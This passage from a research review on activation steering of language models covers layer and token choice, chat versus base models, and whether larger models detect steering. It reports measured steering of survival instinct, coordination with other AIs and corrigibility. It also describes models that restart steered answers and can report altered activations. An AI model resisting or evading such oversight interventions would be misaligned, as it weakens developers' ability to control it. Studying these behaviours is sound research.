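To find the best layer, researchers build a vector at every layer, steer with each one and keep the layer with the largest effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this with CAA vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a personality trait, an opinion or a risky inclination. From a typical set of 1,000 questions, they used 400 to build the vectors, 100 to choose the layer and 500 for the final test. Testing on the same questions used to choose the layer would have inflated its score, because the best of 32 or more results is partly due to luck.

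At each layer, they added the vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit difference, the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer. They fitted a straight line through the seven average differences and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the logit difference rises from −1 at a multiplier of −1 to 3 at a multiplier of 1 (invented numbers), the steerability is 2. The table gives their best layers as relative depths.

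| Chat model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 40 | 21 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 14 | 0.54 |

Within each model, the same layer was best for most of the question sets. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep on the sets where steering worked worst in the 7B Llama and the Qwen model, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. A poor choice of layer therefore doesn't explain why some behaviours barely responded.

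The best layer for steering is at a similar relative depth in the two Llama 2 sizes, and its depth in the 70B model is close to the 0.4 that Ali and colleagues found for refusal. The best relative depth differs more between model families. In Llama-2-7B it corresponds to layer 16 of Qwen-1.5-14B, but the best layer in that model is 21. Raj found a similar split among four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were at relative depths of about 0.35 to 0.52 in two Llama models and Mistral, but at 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. In these sweeps, the developer seems to affect the best layer more than the size does.

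The best layer may also depend on the behaviour more than Tan and colleagues' results suggest. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports the best layers for four tasks on a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. For refusal they were layers 20, 10 and 8 respectively, and for sentiment 21, 16 and 15. But steering often failed even at the best layer. For refusal on the Qwen model, it moved 71% of inputs the wrong way. When no layer works reliably, small differences can decide which one ranks first, so the variation in best layer is probably partly noise.

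Sweeps that use the same multipliers at every layer have a further weakness. The lengths of activations and steering vectors both change with depth, but not always in proportion, so a layer can score best because the steering was stronger relative to its activations. Raj avoided much of this problem by scanning all layers at multipliers of −1 and +1, then trying nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one.

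### Can a cheaper measurement find the layer?

A full sweep takes many runs because each layer has to be tested at several steering strengths. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a sweep of 22 layers at five strengths came to 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. Testing every layer of an 80-layer model at the same five strengths would take 400 runs.

Their shortcut uses the activations that went into the steering vector. They measure how far each training activation lies along the vector and compare the examples that show the behaviour with those that don't:

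d′ = |mean with − mean without| / √((variance with + variance without) / 2)

A high d′ means that the two groups are far apart relative to their spread. d′ measures this separation only along the direction that will steer the model, whereas a trained classifier can use any direction that separates the groups. The researchers computed d′ at each layer and steered only at the three layers where it was highest, which took 15 runs instead of 110.

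The tests covered five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and the best of the three layers with the highest d′ gave 97%. Each behaviour had only 50 test questions. The sweep covered layers 10 to 31 in every model, so it left out the last ten of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers.

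Billa's predictor uses the logit lens, which shows a model's developing answer at an intermediate layer. It converts the residual stream there into token probabilities as if that layer were the last one. Billa calculates the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the most probable token at that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, this share was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

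Billa tested the predictor on pairs of opposed concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. For each pair, Billa compared the highest share at any layer with the largest change that steering produced in the target answer's probability. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 across five models, with 23 or 24 pairs per model. It was high partly because steering almost never works for concepts that never appear in the logit lens. Among concepts with a peak share above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B.

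The predictor also helped to choose layers. When Billa tried to steer prompts about London toward Paris, steering at Gemma-2-2B's middle layer, 13, did not change the completions at all. At layer 22, where the predictor peaked for these prompts, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". But for geography prompts, the predictor was highest at the last layer, where steering did almost nothing. Leaving that layer out of the search solved the problem.

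These layers are later than the middle layers that worked best in the sweeps above, probably because the task is different. Changing the next word from "London" to "Paris" requires a direction that raises the probability of one token, which a layer near the output can supply. Making an answer more sycophantic requires changing many words, with no single correct one, so the later layers have more to compute. Hundia and colleagues point out that Billa's predictor doesn't apply to such behaviours because it requires a known correct token.

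### What the Pythia models show about size

Billa also ran the test on five sizes of Pythia, a family of base models that EleutherAI trained on the same data.

| Measure | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts classed as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average peak of the predictor | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Average change in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

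The number of concepts predicted to be steerable rises with model size from 5 to 9 and stops growing at 2.8 billion parameters. Billa classed a concept as steerable if the predictor exceeded 0.1 at some layer, so these counts don't measure whether steering worked. Part of the growth may occur because the predictor tracks whether the model answers a prompt correctly, and larger models answer more prompts correctly.

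The last row shows the effect of steering. Billa correctly describes it as a roughly 3.4-fold increase from the smallest model to the largest, but all of that increase happens between 160M and 410M. The 410M and 6.9B models tie for the highest average of the five. Billa added each vector at its natural length, so the relative strength of steering may also have varied between sizes. The Pythia results therefore suggest that very small models lack some concepts, but they don't show that steering keeps getting stronger with size.

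### Changing only the token

Researchers usually choose one token for extracting vectors and use it for everything. The prompts of Davarmanesh and colleagues all ended with the four tokens that the Llama 3 chat template adds to open the assistant's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Any of them can supply the activations, and the earlier study that introduced the 512 concepts always used the closing marker. The table shows the scores on Llama-3.1-8B for each choice, all with 0/1 labels.

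| Token | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen layer by layer | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

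Vectors from the closing marker rarely steer this model toward fears, but vectors from two tokens earlier succeed about three quarters of the time. A researcher who used only the closing marker would wrongly conclude that the model can hardly be steered toward fears. For moods, the closing marker beats the earlier token by 26 points. No single token is best for every class, and choosing among four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² combinations, too many to test.

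Davarmanesh and colleagues instead let the model's attention choose. Half of their prompts begin with a prefix that brings out the concept. Each later token draws on the prefix through attention, and some draw on it far more than others. At every layer, they measure the total attention weight that each of the four tokens gives to the prefix, take the highest total over all the prompts, and use the token with the highest value:

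chosen token = the t that maximises (highest total over prompts of Σ A(t, j))

Here A(t, j) is the attention weight that token t gives to prefix token j. If a token hardly draws on the prefix, the difference between prompts with and without the prefix will contain little information about the concept. The result still depends on details of the rule. Using the average over prompts instead of the highest value lowered the overall score from 78.2% to 73.1%, and the score for loved places from 77.9% to 52.7%.

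The choice of token has a similar effect on simpler vectors. Difference-in-means scored 42.1% when computed from the closing marker and 74.4% when computed from tokens chosen using attention. The second score was within four points of the much more complex predictor that the group normally uses, so in this test choosing better tokens improved the score far more than switching methods did.

The second step in their method, switching to graded labels, brought the average to 94.8%. If the chosen token gives the prefix 0.6 of its attention in one prompt and 0.1 in another, those numbers become the labels, so the second prompt influences the vector much less. Plain linear regression gained even more from the change, rising from 50.8% to 83.5%. Standard difference-in-means can't use graded labels because it only compares two groups.

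The full method scored lower on the 70B models than on the 8B model. The researchers did not publish a token-by-token table for the larger models, so it is unknown whether the choice of token matters as much for them.

Hundia and colleagues found similar effects when they steered toward personality traits in free text. They compared three ways to extract a difference-in-means vector: averaging over all response tokens, using the last response token, and using the last token before the response. The table shows two of their cases, scored from 0 to 1 at the best layer for each choice.

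| Behaviour and model | Average over response | Last response token | Last token before response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

Without steering, these models scored about 0.4 on survival instinct and 0.3 on hallucination, so steering with the wrong token had little effect even after a search over layers. The choice of token also affected how well d′ predicted the best layer. The layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 89% of the available improvement with the response average, but only 33% with the last response token.

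### One layer or many

In their third step, Davarmanesh and colleagues choose which layers to steer. For each attention head, they test whether the chosen token attends to the prefix more than chance would explain. They shuffle the head's attention weights across the tokens 500 times and count how often the prefix receives at least as much attention as it did before shuffling. If this happens in fewer than 1% of the shuffles, they count the result as significant. A layer's score is the average number of significant results over its heads and the prompts.

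They then steered 25 concepts using only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring layers, and the highest-scoring layers did far better. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering all the layers worked best. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, but steering half of them did about as well.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found much less benefit from extra layers. They steered Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes/no questions about six traits, and for each question they tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers. The useful layers formed a narrow band in the middle, and their vectors pointed in similar directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.65 in the Llama model and as high as 0.92 between neighbouring layers, where 1 means the same direction. Adding a vector at a second layer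 in this band is therefore similar to increasing the steering strength at the first.

Often, only two layers in the best set of three had much effect. In a third of the cases on Llama and 61% on Aya, the set included one of the bottom three layers, where steering does almost nothing. Where a third layer from the middle helped, it added 7 to 8 percentage points.

The best layers also changed from one question to the next. On questions about the desire to create allies, the Llama model chose the trained-for answer with 81.2% probability before steering. Steering at the best fixed layer raised this to 90.3%, but steering at three fixed layers lowered it to 80.6%. Choosing layers for each question raised it to 98.1%, which is an upper bound because the layers were chosen using the correct answers. A predictor that used only the prompt recovered 93% of the best possible gain on Llama and 65% on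 Aya.

Nelwan and Wicaksono also saw the text break down as they steered more layers. They counted a case as severe when the steered text became far less probable under a separate language model. For the allies trait on Llama, there were 30 severe cases with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. Each layer received the full strength, so steering more layers also increased the total steering strength. When they divided the strength by the square root of the number of layers, no trait had more than 17 severe cases.

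Differences in steering strength may explain why one group found that steering nearly all layers worked best and the other found that five were too many. Davarmanesh and colleagues used multipliers of at most 1 when they steered all the layers of the 8B model, but tried values up to 4 when they steered only some. On the 70B model, the largest multipliers were 0.58 for all layers and 6 for some. Weak steering at many layers may have a similar effect to strong steering at a few, while strong steering at many layers ruins the text.

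*First-Order Steering* (2026) reports that steering every layer helps in some models but not in others. In Mistral-7B, it estimates that the effective number of layers contributing to a steering vector is about 11 of 32, more than the narrow band in Nelwan and Wicaksono's models.

A comparison of single-layer and all-layer steering should also build separate vectors for each. Heyman and Vandeputte found that vectors trained to steer a single layer were almost at right angles to those trained for the same layer as part of an all-layer method. A single-layer vector has to produce the whole effect rather than share it with vectors at other layers.

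### Are deeper models more sensitive?

There are two reasons to expect the choice of layer to matter more in deeper models. If the number of useful layers stayed the same as models got deeper, testing only two or three layers would be more likely to miss them. A rule based on relative depth would also become less precise, since an error of 0.1 is about three layers in a 32-layer model and eight in an 80-layer one.

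The best available evidence suggests that the useful band widens with depth, though perhaps not quite in proportion. Davarmanesh and colleagues' attention scores were generally highest in these layers:

| Model | Layers with high scores | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 to 20 of 32 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 to 40 of 80 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, personas and loved places only | also 65 to 75 | 0.81 to 0.94 |

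The main band covers about 16 layers in the small model, roughly half its depth, and about 31 in the 70B model, roughly two fifths. Testing every eighth layer of the 70B model would hit the main band several times. The second band is easier to miss, because a tester who assumed a single peak in the middle would not look there. In Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, the high scores were toward the end of the model, so the pattern depends on model family as well as size.

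These scores show where the tokens attend to the prefix, not where steering works. Tan et al. and Ali et al. steered Llama-2-70B at each layer and plotted the effect, but neither study compares the width of the effective band between model sizes. The best layers agree closely, at relative depths of 0.38 and about 0.4 for Llama 2, and 0.36 in Hao et al.'s sweep of Llama 3. A tester could reasonably start near there for a Llama model of this size. No comparable sweep exists for a Qwen or Gemma model of that size.

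Researchers who steer large models with SAE vectors also have fewer layers to choose from, because someone must first train an SAE at each layer. McKenzie and colleagues had SAEs for the chat version of Gemma-2-27B at only layers 10, 22 and 34. They tried layers 22 and 34 and kept 22 because it produced more of the self-correction they wanted to study. For Llama-3.3-70B, the SAE came from layer 50, but they added its vectors at layer 33 because the results were better there. They acknowledge that choosing layers after seeing results could introduce bias. The way they chose layers could also explain part of any difference between their large and small models.

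### When fixed choices decide the result

On Llama-3.1-8B, average scores in the token table range from 26.6% to 78.2%, a spread of almost 52 points with the same model, concepts and judge. In the same group's tests, the largest gap between that model and a 70B model was about 22 points, with the same kind of labels and number of prompts. A study that uses one token for every model size could therefore report a large effect of size when the difference comes from how well that token suits each model.

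Ali and colleagues tried every layer of each Llama 2 model, so a badly chosen layer can't explain the decline they found. But they kept the strength fixed and always extracted from the last token. The last token is a sensible choice when the answer is a single letter, so the fixed strength is the bigger concern. AxBench tried several strengths but only two layers per model, at quite different relative depths.

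A fair comparison would therefore choose the layer, token and strength separately for each model size, and report scores for other reasonable settings as well as the best ones. If a 70B model scores 80% with its best settings and an 8B model scores from 50% to 90% across plausible settings, the study does not show a clear effect of size.

Searching every layer and token takes more runs in deeper models, so measures like d′ that need little compute would save the most on the largest models. With three candidate tokens and five strengths, a full sweep of an 80-layer model takes 1,200 steered runs per behaviour, while steering only at the three layers with the highest d′ takes 45. Hundia and colleagues tested d′ only on models with up to 9 billion parameters, so someone would first have to run the full sweep on a 70B model to check that d′ still finds the right layers.

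## Are chat models easier to steer than the base models they come from?

Chat models are usually easier to steer when the target is something instruction tuning teaches. In matched pairs of models with up to 27 billion parameters, the same steering method gets the chat model to switch to a different tool more often than the base model, although large base models come close. When tuning has already made a behaviour common, steering can't increase it as much. The evidence is limited because few researchers have steered both models in a pair.

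### Vectors from the chat model can work better in the base model

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, built steering vectors for instructions about an answer's format, its length and the words it may use. They paired requests with and without an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON, a structured data format. They then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last input token and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u.

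For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues calculated how much of u to add separately for each token:

h ← h + (z − h·u) u

Here h·u measures how far the activation h already lies along u, and z is the average of h·u over prompts that contain the instruction. If z were 9, a token with h·u = 2 would receive 7u, and one with h·u = 8 would receive u. Every token therefore ends up with h·u = z. The researchers steered one layer, which they chose using separate prompts while checking that the text stayed fluent.

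The first tests used the chat versions of Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on IFEval's format rules. With no instruction in the prompt, about 10% of answers met the rule by chance, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the unsteered models followed it 60 to 90% of the time, and adding steering clearly helped two of the four. In chat models, then, steering is less effective than a written instruction at producing a format, but combining the two sometimes works better than the instruction alone.

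Length was easier to adjust gradually. Phi-3 wrote a film plot in 324 words without steering, 81 words with a brevity vector at strength 20, and 23 words at strength 40. To exclude a word, the researchers subtracted a vector computed for including it, because a vector computed from instructions not to use the word made it more likely.

Stolfo and colleagues then steered the base versions of the two Gemma models with format vectors from two sources, the base model itself and its chat version. The chat vectors improved instruction following in both base models. For Gemma-2-2B only, the researchers also report that the chat vectors worked better than the base model's own vectors, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. A brevity vector from the 9B chat model also shortened the 9B base model's answers.

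This result suggests that much of what a model needs to carry out such instructions already exists after pretraining. A borrowed vector can change the base model's output only if the base model's later layers respond to that direction, and those layers were never trained to follow instructions. The base model seems to lack a reliable link from the words of the instruction to the direction. It may treat "ensure the output is valid JSON" as one more line of a document, so comparing prompts with and without that line gives a noisier estimate of the direction than it does in the chat model. This explanation fits earlier work, cited by Stolfo and colleagues, in which instruction tuning changed the weights little and strengthened existing mechanisms.

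Another explanation is that a chat vector also carries a general signal to follow the prompt, which would help a base model with any format. Steering the base model with a chat vector for the wrong format would help separate the two explanations.

### Switching tools in matched pairs

A more direct comparison is to steer each model with its own vectors. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for tool calling, in which a model answers a request by naming a program to run, such as a weather lookup or a calendar. They tested 12 chat models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, plus the base versions of the five Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

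Each prompt listed 15 tools, gave a request and opened the tool call, so that the model's next token would begin the tool's name. For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at that position over two or three example requests. To switch the model from tool A to tool B, they subtracted A's average from B's, multiplied the difference by a strength α and added the result once, after the final layer.

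The paper's first version reported success rates of 77 to 100% for chat models, but it counted a switch as successful if the output began with the right token. Four of the tools have names starting with "get", so a model steered toward the directions tool could choose the weather tool and still pass. A revised version requires the full name. The table gives its results for all 210 ordered pairs of tools, using requests that were not used to build the vectors. The last two columns count only the pairs where the unsteered model chose the right tool.

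| Model | Chat, all pairs | Base, all pairs | Chat, right tool at start | Base, right tool at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 27% | 58% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 43% | 60% | 46% |

Steering switches the chat model more often than the base model in all three pairs. The last two columns show that this is not because base models often misread the request. Without steering, the Gemma 3 4B base model chose the right tool in only 140 of the 210 cases, compared with 196 for the chat model, but leaving out its mistakes hardly changes the gap.

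A smaller test with five tools covers more sizes. The table shows how many of 60 attempts succeeded at two strengths.

| Model | Chat, α = 0.7 | Base, α = 0.7 | Chat, α = 1 | Base, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 12 | 39 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 | 35 | 60 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54 | 40 | 60 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59 | 48 | 60 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 34 | 58 | 45 |

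Base models become much easier to steer as they grow. At α = 1, the 27B base model nearly matches its chat version, though the Gemma chat models from 4B upward reach the maximum score, so the scores can't show any larger lead. At α = 0.7, the gap between chat and base models shrinks more slowly across the three largest Gemma pairs, from 15 attempts to 14 to 11. Steering probably depends less on instruction tuning in larger models.

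Base models also have a narrower range of usable steering strengths in this task. In a sweep of strengths on Gemma 3 4B, the chat model's success rate reached 100% at α = 1 and stayed there up to α = 3, while the base model's rate peaked at 80%, then fell to 65%. Each point came from only 20 pairs, but testing both models at one high strength would overstate how much tuning helps.

The chat models' advantage is less consistent on realistic tool lists. On an airline task, steering reached the target in 97% of attempts on the 27B base model and 77% on the 27B chat model. On a retail task, the 12B base model led by 93% to 80%. These tests had only 30 pairs each, used the looser scoring and reused the test requests to build the vectors, so they are only weak evidence that tuning makes models harder to steer. With full names on another list of real tools, the chat models led by 37% to 10% at 4B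 but only 33% to 27% at 27B.

### Why the chat model's vectors have more effect

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's last step, which scores each token in the vocabulary by how well the final activation matches that token's stored output direction. A vector added after the last layer therefore raises a tool's score only to the extent that it points along the output direction of the tool's first token. In chat models, the steering vectors aligned with that direction 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly as in base models.

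For example, suppose that in both models the steering vector has length 10 and a token's output direction has length 1, but their cosine similarity is 0.10 in the base model and 0.17 in the chat model. Ignoring the rescaling before the last step, the vector adds 1 to the token's score in the base model and 1.7 in the chat model. This multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7 in the base model and 5.5 in the chat model.

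This alignment is unusually important because the researchers added the vector after the final layer, where no later layer can turn a badly aligned vector into a useful one. A vector added in the middle of the model, as in Stolfo and colleagues' tests, may depend much less on alignment, which could be one reason base models responded to borrowed format vectors.

The first version of the tool-calling paper went further and argued that pretraining forms the representation of the right tool, and instruction tuning later connects it to the output. Its main evidence was that researchers could identify the correct tool from a base model's activations more often than the model named it. On a benchmark of realistic requests, the Gemma 3 4B base model named the correct tool only 3% of the time, but the researchers could identify it 75% of the time by comparing the model's activations with each tool's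 average.

Two controls weaken the argument. A small text encoder that saw only the request, with no tool list, identified the correct tool 81% of the time. The base model's activations may therefore reflect the topic of the request rather than a choice of tool. The gap also does not hold for every base model. Qwen3 4B's base version named the right tool 58% of the time, and 80% when the researchers started the call for it. Starting the call did not help the Gemma base models. Tuning probably strengthens the connection to the output in the Gemma and Llama pairs, but the evidence that the choice of tool already exists before tuning is weaker than the 75% figure suggests.

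The smallest Gemma pair shows that finding a concept inside a model does not guarantee that steering will work. At one layer, SAEs found 77 features specific to individual tools in the 270M base model but only 16 in its chat version. Neither version could be steered. Each reached the target in 14 of 210 cases, the rate expected by chance. The steering vectors were differences between averages, not SAE features, but the unsteered models also named the right tool in only 14 cases. If a model cannot choose between tools, a vector has no choice to redirect, however many tool features the model contains.

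### How chat templates move the reading point

Comparisons between base and chat models also depend on which token the steering vector is taken from. A chat model's input usually ends with a template token, just before the answer begins, while a base model's usually ends with the request itself, often with a full stop. Using the last token in both models can therefore mean comparing two quite different positions.

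Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a thesis from ETH Zürich, notes that chat templates also differ in length between models, which can change the best token to read activations from. The effect depends on the behaviour being steered. To make models answer in German, Akar read activations near the end of German and English responses, a position base models also have. The refusal vector came from harmful and harmless requests without responses, so Akar had to read activations from the template tokens between the request and the start of the answer.

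Wu and colleagues opened the tool call for every model, so the vector always came from the quotation mark just before the tool's name. The text before that mark still differed, because chat models saw their own template and base models saw a plain prompt ending in "Answer:". Some of the measured gap between chat and base models could therefore come from the prompt format.

Text added to a prompt can change a model's answers as much as a steering vector does. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering keeps working when the prompt changes but the vector and its strength do not. On Llama-2-13B-chat, a CAA vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.67 to 0.75. Adding a preamble that described the same questions as part of an evaluation by an AI governance body raised the steered model's probability further, to 0.86. The paper does not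 report how the preamble affected the unsteered model, so the preamble may have encouraged refusal on its own.

### Moving vectors and SAE features between versions

If the chat and base versions of a model share their directions, a vector from one should also work in the other. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by steering the base version with vectors from the chat version. Wu and colleagues tested transfer both ways on Gemma 3 4B, but only for identifying which tool a request calls for. They gave both versions the same plain prompt and identified the tool, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly, by comparing activations with each tool's average activations from either version.

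| Layer (of 34) | Base model, own vectors | Base model, chat vectors | Chat model, own vectors | Chat model, base vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| 22 | 55% | 51% | 62% | 52% |
| 33 | 57% | 31% | 55% | 52% |

In the middle layers, vectors borrowed from the other version kept 78 to 93% of the accuracy of a model's own vectors. At the last layer, the chat model's vectors were only slightly better than chance on the base model, while the base model's vectors still worked well on the chat model. Instruction tuning may add something near the output that the base model lacks, and change the middle layers less. The vectors transferred much less well when each version used its own prompt format, so testers who borrow vectors should use the same format for both versions. As the 270M model shows, a vector that identifies the right tool may still fail to steer the model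 to select it.

Training an SAE at every layer of both the base and chat models takes a lot of compute, so testers sometimes steer a chat model with features from an SAE trained on its base model. Steering needs only the feature's vector, which fits the chat model because both models' residual streams have the same width. But testers who do this assume that tuning hasn't changed the direction or what it represents. A feature that represented polite phrasing in the base model might affect the assistant's whole manner in the chat model. A behaviour that barely existed before tuning, such as declining a request in the assistant's voice, might have no feature in the base model's SAE.

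Some methods depend more heavily on the transfer. Auto Steer, for instance, sets features to chosen values, so the SAE must measure the current activations correctly as well as supply a direction. A mismatched SAE can give the wrong value for a feature's current activation, which leads the method to steer by the wrong amount.

Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which both difference-in-means vectors and SAEs carried over between base and chat models. Wu and colleagues' SAEs also found similar numbers of tool-specific features in the base and chat versions of larger models, with 49 in the 4B base model and 50 in its chat version, and 78 in both versions of the 12B model. The 1B model changed more, from 11 in the base version to 36 in the chat version at the same layer. But equal counts do not show that the features are the same. A direct test would steer a chat model with features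 from an SAE trained on its base model, then with features from an SAE trained on the chat model, and score both on the same concepts over a range of steering strengths.

### How much room tuning leaves

A chat model may look harder to steer because tuning has already produced the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that instruction-tuned models can lean toward some personas and concepts without steering. It therefore measures how much the model's preference for an answer changes as steering strength increases, the slope used by Tan and colleagues, rather than how often the steered model shows the behaviour.

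In FaithSteer-Bench, Ding and colleagues steered both Llama-2-7B and its chat version at layer 13, partly to study the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback. But their results tables cover only the chat version, so we can't compare slopes or gains to see which model is easier to steer. The results do show how much room for steering the chat model has on different behaviours. The table gives the average probability of the target answer in Llama-2-7B-chat with and without a CAA vector, and the last column gives the rough change in odds calculated from these averages.

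| Behaviour | Unsteered | Steered | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Survival instinct | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Self-awareness | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| Refusal | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 1.4 |

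The table leaves out hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) because the paper lists identical scores for both under every steering method for this model, which looks like a copying error.

The two largest gains came from the two behaviours that the unsteered model showed least. Refusal gained less than coordinating with other AIs, but its odds changed by as much. Refusal was at 65% here, far from its ceiling, so post-training does not always leave a chat model with no room to gain. Self-awareness hardly changed despite having plenty of room, which suggests that the vector was poor or the concept is hard to steer.

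A steering method can fail a benchmark because the unsteered model already gives the target answer with high probability. FaithSteer-Bench counts a method as controllable only if it raises the target answer's probability by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, so no method can pass on a model that starts above 0.85. On refusal, CAA failed on Llama-2-7B-chat partly because it raised the probability by only 0.12. It also failed on Gemma-7B, where it raised the probability by 0.16 but reached only 0.58.

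Instruction tuning most clearly makes steering easier when the target is a specific output that the model has learned to connect with a request, as in tool calling. The advantage is smaller in larger models, whose base versions can already be steered well. Tuning leaves steering less room to strengthen behaviours that developers train directly, such as following a stated format, choosing the right tool and refusing harmful requests, and more room to weaken them. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding that refusal was easier to remove from Llama 2 chat models than to add. For traits that tuning does not target, such as a fear of snakes, no one has yet compared base and chat models closely enough to say which are easier to steer.

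## Do larger models detect and resist steering?

Some larger models detect and resist steering a little, but it is unclear whether size is the reason. Llama-3.3-70B occasionally breaks off a steered answer, writes that it has made a mistake and starts again. Four smaller models almost never did this in the same test. Adding one sentence to the prompt makes Llama-3.3-70B do it about four times as often. Many chat models can also sometimes report that someone has altered their activations. That ability depends heavily on post-training, and models trained to detect steering became easier to steer.

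### Restarts in the middle of an answer

McKenzie and colleagues call this behaviour endogenous steering resistance (ESR), in which a model recovers from steering while the researchers are still adding the vector. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability. As the model answered, they steered it toward an SAE feature unrelated to the question. They excluded the 100 features most active in the model's ordinary answer. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because models seldom treat steering toward abstract concepts as abnormal. An arbitrary vector would therefore probably trigger fewer restarts than the vectors they used.

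They set the steering strength separately for each feature, at the level where the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. This made every model go off topic to a similar degree, which avoids the fixed-strength problem in the Llama 2 refusal tests. An LLM judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. The ESR rate is the share of all responses in which the model restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

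Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved in about half of those, for an ESR rate of 3.8%. The other models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses, and their ESR rates were all below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

In one case, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B toward human body positions while it explained probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability properly. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, marking the second down for a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. The effect also occurs without SAE features, as vectors built from random Wikipedia article titles gave a similar ESR rate of 3.6% on the same model.

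### What sets off a restart

A restart could be a response to the steering vector in the model's activations, or only to the off-topic text the model has already written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of its restarts led to a better answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts led to a better answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

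Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the vector keeps pushing the model away. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 cases in which the 70B model had recovered:

| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

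Having some on-topic text to continue raises the score by about 22 points, and the model's own restart raises it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent text explains roughly half of the recovery. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from something inside the model. The comparison also favours the model's own restarts, because it includes only those where the later attempt scored better than the first. The steered continuations of the matched passage were not filtered this way, so the unexplained half is probably an overestimate.

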